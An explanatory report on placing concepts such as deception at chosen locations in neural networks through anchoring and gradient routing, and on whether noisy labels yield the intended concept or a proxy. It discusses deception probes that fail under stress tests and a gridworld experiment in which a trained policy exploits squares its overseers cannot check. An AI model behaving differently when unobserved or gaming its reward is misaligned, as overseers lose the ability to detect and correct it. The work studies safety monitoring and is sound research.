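# Does a concept placed in a neural network with few noisy labels match the intended concept or a correlated proxy?

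## What does it mean to give a concept a fixed place during training?

Concept localization during training is a group of machine-learning methods in which developers decide in advance where a neural network will represent a particular concept. Ordinarily, the network develops its own arrangement of concepts such as colours, viruses or lying as it learns from data, and researchers have to work out that arrangement afterwards. With these methods, developers first choose a *reserved location* and then use a small set of labelled examples to bring the concept there. Because the labels are few and some are wrong, the location may come to hold either the *intended concept*, which is the property the developers had in mind, or a *correlated proxy*, which is a different property that often occurs alongside it and fits the same labels.

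Suppose a company is training a chat model and wants it to represent deception in a place chosen before training starts. When the model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, the *activations*. A list with 4,000 entries is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a *direction* in that space is a fixed way of weighting the entries to get a single score. If z is the activation and v is a direction of length one, the score is the dot product z·v, which measures how far the activation extends along v. The company picks v in advance and wants z·v to be high when the model is deceiving someone and near zero otherwise. *From Stories to Features* (2026) traces the idea that concepts correspond to directions back to arithmetic on word vectors in 2013. The reserved place could also be several directions together (a subspace), a group of neurons or a whole module.

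Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that turn text into activations and activations into output. A *loss function* measures how badly the model is doing. For a language model, the loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. A *regularizer* is an extra term in the loss that penalizes something other than poor performance at the task. The company could penalize the model whenever a text labelled "deceptive" produces an activation that points away from v:

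total loss = prediction loss + λ × (penalty on the labelled texts)

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The *gradient* lists, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. At each training step, a program computes the gradient on a batch of texts and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Why developers want a known place

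A known location would let the company do three things without searching the finished model. It could *monitor* deception by computing z·v while the model runs and raising an alarm at high scores. It could reversibly *suppress* deception by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along v. Or it could *ablate* the location by setting its weights to zero, which permanently removes the content from the model. Ablation matters most to a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can switch off a monitor. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) list hazardous information and the capacity for deception among the few properties whose control might be enough for significant safety guarantees.

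The usual alternative is to train the model first and then search its activations for the concept. The simplest search, one of several that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares, subtracts the average activation on honest texts from the average on deceptive ones and treats the difference as the deception direction. A classifier like this, which predicts a property from the activations, is called a *probe*. Even if a probe works well, its user may not know what it has missed. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, prefer to fix the concept's location during training. In a companion post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, they ask how anyone could know that a search had found every feature related to a concept. The model may have several representations of deception for different contexts, or one that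 it cannot separate from something else. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also object that a probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations, not whether the model uses it.

Fraser and Wielopolski give two reasons for fixing a concept's place early in training. First, networks form much of their internal structure early and are hard to reshape later. Second, few concepts need a fixed place. Researchers who decomposed the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, found millions of features, but only a small subset concerned safety. Reserving places for a handful of concepts should therefore leave the rest of the model's structure unconstrained. This is still a conjecture for language models, since Fraser and Wielopolski's experiments used small networks that reproduce colours.

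Reserving directions for concepts in a large language model is feasible. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that uses a direction for each concept to produce its output. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of comparable open models, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times more computation. Another model produced the labels by annotating more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using a library of over 33,000 concepts. People could not label text at that scale, so how well a direction matches the concept it is named for depends heavily on the automatic annotator.

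### Two ways to use the labels

One way to give a concept a fixed place is *anchoring*, the approach of Fraser and Wielopolski. A regularizer draws the activations of labelled examples toward a reserved direction or subspace, and the gradient of that penalty changes whatever weights it reaches. The other way is *gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, where the label determines which weights an example may change. A text labelled "deceptive" updates the reserved part of the network, and a mask blocks its gradient elsewhere. Both approaches rely on the model learning from unlabelled examples in the same place as labelled ones, a tendency Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once the reserved part has learned something useful from the labelled lies, it also helps the model predict unlabelled lies, which leaves less training pressure to learn about lying anywhere else. Absorption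 makes a small set of labels useful, but it also makes a bad set more harmful, because unlabelled texts could be grouped by whatever the labelled ones happen to share.

### Why the labels are few and imperfect

The first difficulty is the time it takes to label documents by hand. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a collection of about 410 million documents. Someone reading one document a minute would need about 3,400 working years to finish. Developers therefore use keyword filters and small classifiers, as Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering*, but these flag harmless text and miss harmful passages that can be recognized only from context.

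O'Brien and colleagues measured how well such a filter finds text related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract 6,178 terms from relevant scientific papers, then flagged any document that contained two or more of them. On a test set of scientific papers and web documents, the filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were correct matches. The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", which are also common in harmless biology texts. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, which is sensible for keeping dangerous text out of a model. But the same flags would be poor labels for placing the concept "hazardous biology" in a network, since more than half of them would mark documents about something else.

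Deception has no comparable word list, and its definition is unsettled. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be trying to mislead her, or may only have learned a reflex. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to play a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president, denied the breach but added stage directions about its ramrod posture, which looks more like fiction than an attempt to deceive. Given a prompt that identified it as Qwen, a rival model, Gemini held to that identity so firmly that Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its beliefs, in which case a false answer would be honest.

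Deception may be more than one concept. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on an existing deception probe, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single universal probe raised the score by 0.032, while probes matched in hindsight to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. A company that labels a mixed set of examples "deceptive" may therefore be assigning several concepts to one location.

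Labellers also disagree where the policy looks simpler. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues had five language models judge whether replies about drugs and weapons were safe, and each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. Human annotators do no better. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten paid annotators checked each machine-made label against a written rule. Individual annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time overall, and 72.6% on replies the benchmark classes as borderline.

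An error rate alone does not tell the company how much to worry. It also needs to know which examples the errors fall on.

- A *missing label* leaves a deceptive text unmarked, so that it enters training as ordinary text.
- A *random label error* is a wrong label whose probability depends on whether the concept is present and on nothing else about the text. A labeller who overlooks one lie in five, whether the lie is polite or rude, long or short, makes errors of this kind.
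- A *feature-dependent label error* is a wrong label whose probability depends on some other property of the text. A labeller who overlooks polite lies and flags rude truths makes errors of this kind.

Missing labels can also correlate with a feature. If the labeller marks only the rude lies and misses the polite ones, every label given is correct, but the labels fit rudeness as well as they fit lying.

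Feature-dependent errors are easy to find in practice. The keyword filter's false alarms depend on which words a text contains. In one set of conversations, Oesterling and colleagues found that some human raters judging the safety of the model's reply marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such errors into a test, using a monitor that flagged a model for padding its answers with "actually", "exactly" or "quite" but never for "indeed".

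### The question, and three ways to fail

Developers choose a location in the network for the concept, label a small share of the training examples, with some mistakes, and train the network. They then test it on texts that contain either the intended concept or the proxy, but not both. The question is whether activity at the reserved location tracks the concept, the proxy or a mixture of the two.

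If activity at the chosen location tracks the proxy, training has placed the wrong concept there. Suppose a company intended the location to represent deception, but it represents hostility instead. A monitor reading that location would flag an honest customer who loses her temper and miss a charming fraudster. Ablating the location would make the model more polite but no less deceptive.

A second failure is low *coverage*, where the location holds only part of the concept. For example, it might represent lies about facts while misleading omissions are represented elsewhere in the network. A monitor reading that location would then raise no false alarms but would miss many cases of deception, and the model would keep some of its capacity to deceive after ablation.

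The third is low *exclusivity*. Deception is at the intended location, but so is other content, such as the ability to write a fictional villain or track what another person believes. This does the most damage under ablation, which destroys everything at the location. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore add a separate set of terms to repel other content.

The failures can occur together, and they can produce the same error. A monitor that misses a friendly lie may be tracking hostility, or it may be tracking deception with poor coverage. An angry but truthful message helps to distinguish the two, because a location that holds hostility responds to it, while one that holds part of deception does not. The remedies also differ. Labelling more lies of the neglected kinds may improve coverage, but adding more labels of the kind the company already has will not fix a proxy.

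Suppose the company has labelled 200 messages. A hundred are extortion scams, deceptive and hostile in tone, and the other hundred are honest, friendly replies from a help desk. Every label is correct, but the labels fit both "deceptive" and "hostile in tone". A direction that follows hostility can score these messages exactly as a direction that follows deception would. The anchoring penalty is then the same for both, so minimizing it cannot favor one over the other. Under gradient routing, the same hundred messages go to the reserved weights whichever property the company had in mind. Renaming the label "hostile" would not change any step of the training. Adding ten thousand messages from the same two sources would not help either, because both rules would still fit all the labels.

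Only *dissociating examples* (here, friendly lies or angry truths) can break the tie between "deceptive" and "hostile in tone". Without them, the outcome depends on things the labels do not control, such as which property the network learns more readily. Adding them favours the intended concept only if their labels are right. Suppose the company adds 20 friendly lies to its 200 examples, and a labeller who judges by tone marks them honest. "Hostile in tone" now fits all 220 labels and "deceptive" fits only 200, so the labels favour the proxy.

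Existing lie detectors have this problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers that models gave as ordinary assistants and false ones that they gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The instructions at the top of each conversation predicted the label perfectly, so a high score could not show whether a probe tracked truth or the instructions. They then placed both kinds of answer under the same character's instructions. On the 0.5-to-1 scale, where a result below 0.5 means the probe ranks answers backwards, one probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Another, whose training data had paired true and false answers under identical instructions, fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. Yet that second probe scored 0.032 when the false answers followed a formatting instruction and the true ones broke it, because its training data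 had not ruled out that proxy. These probes only read models that had already finished training, whereas at a reserved location the same ambiguous labels would help shape what the network learns there.

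## How does anchoring work, and what did the colour experiments test?

The most detailed published test of anchoring, by Fraser and Wielopolski, used colours. They call their method Sparse Concept Anchoring, and they posted the paper in December 2025 and published it in April 2026 in the proceedings of a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained small networks to reproduce colours and tried to put one concept, red, on an axis they chose. Every colour has exact red, green and blue values, so there is no dispute about whether an example is red. Readers can also see at once which colours an intervention has damaged.

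Each network was an *autoencoder*, which copies its input to its output through a narrow middle layer. The input was a colour, written as three numbers between 0 and 1 for the amounts of red, green and blue. An encoder turned these into four or five numbers (the latent activation), and a decoder turned them back into a colour. The training loss was the squared difference between the input and output colours. The simpler of the two main designs had one hidden layer of 16 units in the encoder and another in the decoder, with about 260 adjustable numbers in all.

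### The parts of the loss

The network first rescales the encoder's output z to length one, ẑ = z/‖z‖, so that all activations lie on the surface of a sphere. The dot product ẑ·v is then the cosine of the angle between the activation and the reserved direction v. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Without rescaling, a network could raise its score along v by making an activation longer instead of turning it towards v. Fixing the length removes one degree of freedom, so the network needs four dimensions to represent a colour's three independent numbers. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, a post about an earlier experiment in the same project, gives this as the reason for a four-dimensional middle layer.

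The full loss adds several penalties to the reconstruction error:

total loss = reconstruction error + λ₁ × separation + λ₂ × anchor + any further concept terms

The *separation* term keeps activations from crowding together. It takes the cosine of the angle between the activations of each pair of colours in a training batch of 64, raises it to the hundredth power, and averages the results. Because the power is so high, only close neighbours add much to the penalty. A pair with a cosine of 0.99, about 8 degrees apart, contributes 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9, about 26 degrees apart, contributes less than 0.0001. Separation uses no labels and applies to every colour.

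The *anchor* term applies only to labelled colours:

anchor loss = 1 − ẑ·v

Fraser and Wielopolski set v to the first latent axis, (1, 0, 0, 0). The anchor penalty for a labelled colour is 0 if its activation points in the same direction as v, 1 if it is at a right angle to v and 2 if it points the opposite way. Unlabelled colours have no anchor penalty, wherever they lie. The anchor term alone would allow the network to map every colour to v, but then the decoder could not distinguish them, and both the reconstruction error and the separation penalty would rise.

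Some concepts need more than one direction. Hue runs in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red, and a circle takes up two dimensions. For a concept like this, developers reserve a set of axes D and penalize the part of a labelled activation that lies outside them:

subspace loss = the sum of ẑᵢ² over all axes i that are not in D

An activation incurs no penalty anywhere inside the reserved axes, so the network can arrange the concept freely within them. In some runs, Fraser and Wielopolski used about 108 further labels to draw vivid colours into the first two dimensions, mainly to make the latent space readable as a colour wheel. When they later zeroed the weights for a hue subspace placed in this way, the network could no longer reproduce coloured inputs but still reproduced black, grey and white. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* suggests reserving more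 dimensions than a concept is likely to need when its shape is unknown. With imperfect labels, the spare dimensions could also encode whatever else the labelled examples share.

Both penalties also have a *repulsive* version, which can apply to every example and so needs no labels. One sums the squared coordinates along the reserved axes, which pushes all activations out of them. The other is max(0, ẑ·u), which penalizes any activation within 90 degrees of a chosen direction u.

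Repulsion that pushes every colour off the red axis also pushes red off, so Fraser and Wielopolski changed the weights λ over the 1,500 steps of training. In the runs that used repulsion, it started strong and cleared the axis, the anchor became dominant from about step 200, and the penalty on the reserved axis fell to nearly zero by step 750. They found no set of fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments, so they tuned the schedules by hand while watching pictures of the latent space as it formed. They could see whether the colours had settled into a wheel, but a developer placing the concept of deception in a language model would have no such picture to check.

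### Only the average labelled activation counts

The anchor loss has a simple property that bears directly on bad labels. Suppose n labelled examples have activations ẑ₁, ẑ₂, …, ẑₙ, and let m be the average of those activations. Adding up their losses gives

Σ(1 − ẑᵢ·v) = n − (Σẑᵢ)·v = n(1 − m·v)

The anchor loss depends on the labelled examples only through their number and their average activation, m. Two labelled sets with the same size and the same m therefore have the same anchor loss, even if one consists of clear cases of the concept and the other mixes extreme cases with mistakes.

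Averaging examples preserves what they have in common and tends to cancel their differences. In the average of the company's hundred extortion scams, details such as a bank or a parcel partly cancel, but deception and hostility both remain, so the anchoring penalty cannot favour either.

The anchor can also pull harder on a mislabelled example than on a correctly labelled one. If an activation lies at an angle θ to v, its loss is 1 − cos θ, which changes with the angle at a rate of sin θ. For a correctly labelled example 10 degrees from v, this rate is 0.17. For a mislabelled example at a right angle to v, it is 1, almost six times as much. A few mislabelled examples can therefore have a disproportionate effect, at least until training moves their activations towards v.

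Missing labels at random does less harm than missing them selectively. Over a long run, each kind of example counts in the sum in proportion to its labelling rate, the probability that it receives a label. If a labeller misses half of all the reds at random, every labelling rate halves. This has the same effect on the expected loss as halving λ, so the pull weakens but keeps its direction. If the labeller misses only the reds that lean toward purple, the average shifts toward orange.

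### Suppressing and ablating red

Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment from different random starting points. Each run had an average of 83 labels for red (give or take 8) among 96,064 training samples. In both main experiments, all 60 networks developed the intended arrangement, with red at the reserved direction.

In the first experiment, the networks had four latent dimensions and only attractive terms. Fraser and Wielopolski applied suppression just before the decoder:

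ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ·v)v

The decoder then has almost nothing left from which to reconstruct a pure red. If it outputs middle grey instead, the average squared error over the three colour channels should be 0.25. In the network presented in detail, red came out as dark grey with an error of 0.284, while the errors for lime and purple stayed at 0.000.

They also checked whether the error caused by suppression fell smoothly with distance from red. They scored each colour's similarity to pure red from its hue, saturation and brightness. A vivid orange, 30 degrees from red on the colour wheel, scores two thirds. Given the geometry of suppression, error should grow with the square of similarity, so orange should have a little under half as much error as red. R², the share of the variation in error across colours that this rule accounts for, was 0.95 ± 0.02 across the 60 networks and 0.99 in the one they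 selected. Suppression also worked when red was the only anchored concept, with an error of 0.23 for red and none for the other listed colours.

In the same network, ablating the first latent dimension raised the error for red by 0.33, as intended, but also raised the error for cyan by 0.34. R² against the cube of similarity, the measure used to judge ablation, was only 0.37.

Cyan is the opposite of red, with full green and blue and no red. The anchor term had pulled red to the positive end of the first axis, but nothing in the loss kept other colours away from the negative end, and cyan ended up there. Suppression did not affect cyan because it acts only on activations that point toward v, as the full formula in the paper's appendix shows. Ablation removes the whole axis, including the negative end where cyan lies.

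This is a failure of exclusivity, and better labels would not have prevented it. The labelling rule never marked cyan as red, and neither would perfect labels, so the model could still have represented cyan along the axis. A monitor that flags high scores along v would have missed cyan, because its score was negative. A company that tested its deception direction only for false alarms could make the same mistake, and would discover what else was on the axis only after deleting it.

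To fix this, Fraser and Wielopolski added repulsion. They gave the networks a fifth latent dimension, pushed every colour off the first axis early in training, and penalized any activation that pointed toward that axis's negative end. In the network they selected, ablation now raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan and the other listed colours at 0.00. They had expected an error of about one third if a deleted red came out as a random colour. That match is weak evidence about where red went, because black, yellow and magenta are each exactly one third away from red on this measure.

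The repair was less reliable than suppression. Across 60 networks, R² for ablation was 0.86 ± 0.15, against 0.98 for the selected network. Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the spread to the rescaling step, which stretches whatever remains of an activation after ablation back to length one, in a direction that differs from network to network. Fraser has since reported a fix on the project's funding page, Manifund's *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*. The fix is to choose in advance what a deleted concept should turn into.

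They also chose which networks to present using information that would be unavailable for a concept like deception. From each set of 60, they kept the networks that no other network beat on all three of reconstruction error, orderliness of the latent space and selectivity, and then took the one with the highest selectivity. Selectivity was the R² described above, which depends on knowing how similar every test colour is to red. This similarity can be calculated for colours, but a company with 60 candidate models has no formula for how similar a message is to pure deception. If it ranked the models by agreement with its own labels instead, a model that had learned hostility rather than deception could come first.

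The choice of network matters little for suppression, where the typical network did nearly as well as the best, but it matters more for ablation. Fraser and Wielopolski also derived the squared rule for suppression from the geometry, whereas for ablation they observed that error followed the cube of similarity and then offered a hypothesis to explain it. The 0.98 for ablation therefore describes one chosen network well, but is weaker evidence of how the method will perform when it is used again.

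### What the noisy labels were

Fraser and Wielopolski describe their labels as noisy, and the whole case for tolerance of bad labels depends on what kind of noise this was. A formula produced the labels. Each time a colour came up in training, its chance of receiving the label "red" was

p = 0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

where r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue. The program then drew a random number to decide, so the same colour could receive the label in one batch and miss it in the next. In the earlier experiment, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* used a similar rule, under which pure red received its label about half the time. It presents the randomness as a stand-in for labelling internet text, where labels may be incomplete, inconsistent or uncertain.

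The training colours came from a grid with eight evenly spaced levels of each primary, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 colours. Each run drew 96,064 colours, so each colour came up about 188 times. These figures are enough to work out where the labels fell.

| Colour | (r, g, b) | Chance of a label at each draw | Expected labels per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red | (1, 0, 0) | 8% | 15.0 |
| Red with one step of green | (1, 1/7, 0) | 4.4% | 8.3 |
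| Red with one step of blue | (1, 0, 1/7) | 4.4% | 8.3 |
| Red, one step darker | (6/7, 0, 0) | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| Orange | (1, 4/7, 0) | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 0.03% | 0.06 |
| Cyan | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The average chance of a label across all 512 colours is 0.09%, which gives about 86 expected labels per run, consistent with the 83 ± 8 that Fraser and Wielopolski report. Only about 15 fall on pure red. If "red" meant only pure red, more than four in five labels would be wrong, and 92% of the true reds would go unlabelled.

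Hardly any of the labelling mistakes are serious, even though the labels look very inaccurate when counted that way. Nearly two thirds of the labels fall within two grid steps of pure red, and many people would call those colours red too. Yellow receives a label about once in every 17 runs.

The mistakes are also balanced between orange and pink. Green and blue enter the formula in the same way, so a red that leans toward orange is as likely to receive a label as one that leans equally far toward pink. Of the 86 expected labels, about 29 go to colours with more green than blue, 29 to colours with more blue than green, and 28 to colours with equal amounts. The average labelled colour is (0.95, 0.13, 0.13), a slightly softened red. The anchor loss uses the average of the activations, which may differ from the activation of the average colour, but the labels don't consistently push it toward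 orange or pink.

The chance of a label depended only on how red a colour was. The label errors were not strictly random, because a near-red was much more likely than a green to receive a wrong label. But the errors followed the intended concept, and none of the colour experiments included errors that follow a different property, such as politeness when the intended concept is lying.

The data also contained no close proxy for red. The grid contains every combination of the three primaries exactly once, so the amount of red in a colour carries no information about the amount of green or blue. The nearest proxy was vividness, which would fit the labels nearly as well as red because almost all the labelled colours are vivid. Yet suppression left lime and purple intact, and they are also vivid, so the reserved direction did not represent vividness. This was a mild success for anchoring, but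 the test was easy because the network saw vivid greens and blues throughout training and had to distinguish them from red to reproduce them. The company's model would get much less help from its training data if nearly all the lies in it were also hostile.

The colour experiments show that anchoring can work with a few labels that become gradually less frequent for colours further from the concept. They do not test whether a proxy could be anchored instead of the concept. That would have required a second property that correlated with redness among the labelled colours but not among other colours.

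The 0.09% figure can make the labels seem scarcer than they are, because it counts repeated draws of the same 512 colours. The 83 labels amount to about one for every six colours, and pure red alone receives around 15. A language model trains on far more varied examples, most of which appear only once or a few times, so labelling 0.09% of its training text would cover the concept much less evenly.

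### From colours to language

Fraser and Wielopolski nevertheless hope that the tolerance for noisy labels will carry over to *transformers*, the kind of network behind current language models. They propose labelling whole passages, either automatically or by source, and applying a weak anchor to every token in a labelled passage. They think this may be enough because anchoring coped well with noise in the colour networks. The argument is somewhat convincing for missing or fuzzy labels, since these weaken the pull towards the intended concept without biasing its direction.

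Labelling passages by their source can introduce a systematic pattern that the noise in the colour experiments did not have. If a company labels everything from an archive of scam emails as deceptive, it also labels the archive's typical vocabulary, tone and formatting. Every email shares these features, so they stay in the average activation along with the deception.

Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that similarity between colours is unambiguous, whereas in language it depends on context, labels are subjective and concepts may take up many more dimensions. It is also unclear at which layers of a transformer to apply the anchor. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* adds that information about a concept might bypass an intervention in a transformer, because it can reach later layers by other routes, including from earlier tokens where the concept appeared. Ablation may also show an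 attacker what the developers removed, because the encoder's output for a deleted colour could be unusually short before rescaling.

Fraser began testing transformers in July 2026, and the progress reports on Manifund describe six anchoring experiments, each with hypotheses fixed in advance. The model learned a small language of colour mixing, with equations such as "red + blue = purple". The aim was to anchor red in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and updates at every layer. This time the labels were coarser, marking an equation as containing red without indicating which token was red.

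In the first experiment, red moved to the reserved direction, but the other colours moved toward it too. Fraser had deliberately left out the repulsive terms, and the anchor pulled on every token in a labelled equation, including the plus sign and any colours that appeared next to red. Restoring repulsion reduced the drift. Limiting the pull to the first colour in the equation also reduced it, but that requires knowing which token carries the concept, which developers working with ordinary text would not know.

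Fraser's later experiments replaced the average of the anchor loss over all the tokens in an equation with a soft minimum, which gives most of the weight to the token whose activation is already closest to v. This picked out the red token even when it could come first or second, and worked about as well as specifying its position. Colour-mixing accuracy was essentially unchanged. In the final tests, the anchor's weight could stay constant after all, but the repulsion still needed its schedule, because a constant repulsion with the same total strength lost the gradual fading from red to other colours.

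The soft minimum is a sensible way to handle labels that cover a whole passage, but it could strengthen a proxy because it pulls hardest on whichever activation is already closest to v. If threatening words appeared in nearly every labelled lie and their activations happened to be closer to v early in training, the pull would act mostly on the threats. In Fraser's equations, the presence of red defined the labels, and the reports describe no run in which a second property was correlated with red.

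One of Fraser's side experiments, which used no anchor, suggests that labels could miss some of a network's representations of a concept. A transformer learned to mix colours written as names, such as "red", and colours written as numerical codes, such as "#f00". When no equation contained both formats, the model learned each well but represented them differently. Even a version trained on equations that mixed names with codes kept the representations separate. Labelling only the named reds might therefore anchor one representation of red and leave the other elsewhere in the network. The reports do not yet cover suppression or ablation in a transformer, so it is unknown whether removing the anchored part would stop the model from using red.

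## Do methods that mask gradients tolerate bad labels?

Gradient routing has had harder tests than anchoring. Researchers have tried it on language models of up to 32 billion parameters, sometimes after hiding labels or adding wrong ones on purpose. Unlike anchoring, it leaves the loss unchanged, because a label only determines which weights an example can update.

Cloud and colleagues do this with a small change to some of the network's layers. If z is a layer's normal output, the layer passes on

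m × z + (1 − m) × stop(z)

where stop(z) has the same value as z but lets no gradient back through it. The result equals z whatever m is, so the model's prediction does not change. With m = 1, the example trains the weights behind z as usual. With m = 0, its gradient cannot reach them through z. Developers can choose m separately for each neuron and each kind of example, so a text labelled "deceptive" could have m = 1 at the reserved neurons and m = 0 at the others.

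A single wrong label should do little harm when gradients are masked. If a labeller marks a pancake recipe as deceptive, the reserved neurons learn a little about pancakes, but nothing pulls the recipe's activation towards those of lies. Ablation later deletes what those neurons learned, which hardly affects the model if its ordinary weights have learned the same things from other recipes.

### How unlabelled examples reach the reserved location

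Cloud and colleagues break absorption into three steps: training on labelled examples creates broadly useful features at the reserved location, those features reduce the model's errors on related unlabelled text, and the smaller errors produce smaller gradients for learning the same features elsewhere.

The third step depends on timing, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose predicting lies well requires a total contribution of 1, of which the reserved weights supply a and the other weights b. The remaining error is 1 − a − b, and every gradient is proportional to it. If the labelled lies come first, they raise a to 1 and the error falls to zero, so b stays at 0 when the unlabelled lies follow. If the two kinds are mixed together, labelled lies raise only a, while unlabelled ones raise both a and b. If a share q of the lies has labels and both parts learn equally fast, a ends at 1/(2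 − q). With half the lies labelled, the reserved weights would supply only two thirds of the total. They may supply more in real networks, because a feature with a head start can reinforce itself, and Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption may amplify the features that cause it.

If this explanation is right, absorption should fail when the reserved part is inactive on unlabelled text, because the second step cannot happen. This is supported by one of their experiments, which trained 28-million-parameter models on children's stories and tried to remove the fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When some labels were missing, routing followed by ablation removed more than leaving out the labelled stories did. An older design sent each story through only one of two modules, so unlabelled stories never passed through the reserved one. That design removed nothing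 unless every tree story had a label.

The same experiment shows that a proxy can easily enter the routing rule. Cloud and colleagues routed a word in the labelled stories more strongly the more common it was in tree stories relative to other stories. On a scale where 0 means full routing and 1 means none, "tree" had a weight of 0 and "bird" had 0.585, because "bird" was about four times as common in tree stories. Some of what the model learned about birds therefore went to the neurons reserved for trees. After ablation, the model also did worse on the stories it should still have handled well, but the overall score does not show whether the decline was largest for stories about birds.

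### One word and its neighbours

In their best-known language experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web text and labelled only the word "California". Whenever it was the next word, they let the gradient pass through only one dimension of the residual stream, from layer 6 to layer 18. They then ranked the model's vocabulary by how closely each word's output vector aligned with that dimension. Three forms of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, none of which they had labelled.

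Cloud and colleagues take this as evidence that narrow labels can localize a broader concept, but it may not be the concept the developer wanted. If the developer wanted "things to do with California", the ranking is disappointing. Sacramento, the state capital, ranks ninth, behind five states other than California. Massachusetts is 16th and Fresno 32nd, and China is just ahead of Berkeley. The location seems to hold something closer to "American states, and to some extent places in general". When Cloud and colleagues made the reserved number large and negative, four of five sample texts mentioned California, one of them in a muddled state-by-state account of education funding, and the fifth was about the nervous system.

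The labels in this experiment were all correct, but a single word fits many concepts, and no labelled example marked Oregon as outside the intended one. The ranking may also overstate the effect of routing. Words with similar uses tend to have similar output vectors in any language model, so Oregon might have been close to California without routing.

A test on virology was closer to a real safety problem. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 word pieces, including "virus" and "pathogens" but also "DNA", "cell" and "vaccine". Ablating the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a collection of text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general educational text, so those neurons also held much that the model needed for general text. A short period of further training reduced the increase on general text to 0.03. The increase on hazardous biology was still 0.18,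 even after retraining on two examples of it. It was 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed word pieces from the calculation, so the effect extended beyond the labelled words. Comparing hazardous biology with general text cannot show whether the effect was limited to virology or also covered harmless cell biology.

### When the model can see which labels are missing

A company that labels only some of its data may also leave signs of which data it has checked. Cloud and colleagues tested this with a small network, the *policy*, that chose moves on a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The policy earned a reward for reaching either one, although the aim was for it to go to the diamond. The diamond's square and the ghost's square each had a fixed probability, as low as 1%, of containing a marker. The developers learned which object the policy had reached only if its square had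 a marker. The policy's input included the markers, so it could behave differently where nobody was checking.

The policy contained a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate that mixed their outputs. Episodes that reached a marked diamond updated only the diamond module, and episodes that reached a marked ghost updated only the ghost module. All other episodes updated both. Cloud and colleagues then switched off the ghost module. With markers on 5% of the squares, the remaining policy did about as well as the comparison methods did with markers on 30%, and it still had some success at 1%. Penalizing marked ghosts instead produced a policy that avoided them but walked to unmarked ghosts when those were nearer.

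Every labelled ghost had a marker, so the labels fitted the proxy "marked ghost" as well as they fitted "ghost". If the ghost module had learned only about marked ghosts, switching it off would have left a policy that sought out unmarked ones. But the remaining policy almost never headed for a ghost alone. The proxy was weak, however, because markers fell on diamonds as often as on ghosts, so a marker by itself did not distinguish them. An extra loss term also helped routing by training the gate to pick the matching module. Without the gate, the modules specialized early in training and then, on average, lost their specialization.

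Critics reran the experiment and found the penalty method more competitive than it had seemed. Its policy did best partway through training, then got worse as it learned to exploit unmarked squares. When the critics set aside some of the labelled episodes to decide when to stop training, the method came close to gradient routing, though it remained slightly worse at 1%. They also objected to treating the grid as a model of supervising systems that people cannot fully evaluate, because the grid's few labels were always correct.

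### Adding wrong labels

Shilov and colleagues tested wrong labels as well as missing ones, using a stricter version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking. It masks the gradients of the weights themselves, which prevents some of the ways labelled text could still change ordinary weights. Developers sort the training text into three pools.

| Pool | Contents | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
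|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Text labelled as the target subject | On | Reserved weights only |
| Retain | Text confidently labelled as something else | Off | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | Everything else | On | All weights |

The retain pool trains the model to manage without its reserved weights, so that ablation does less damage.

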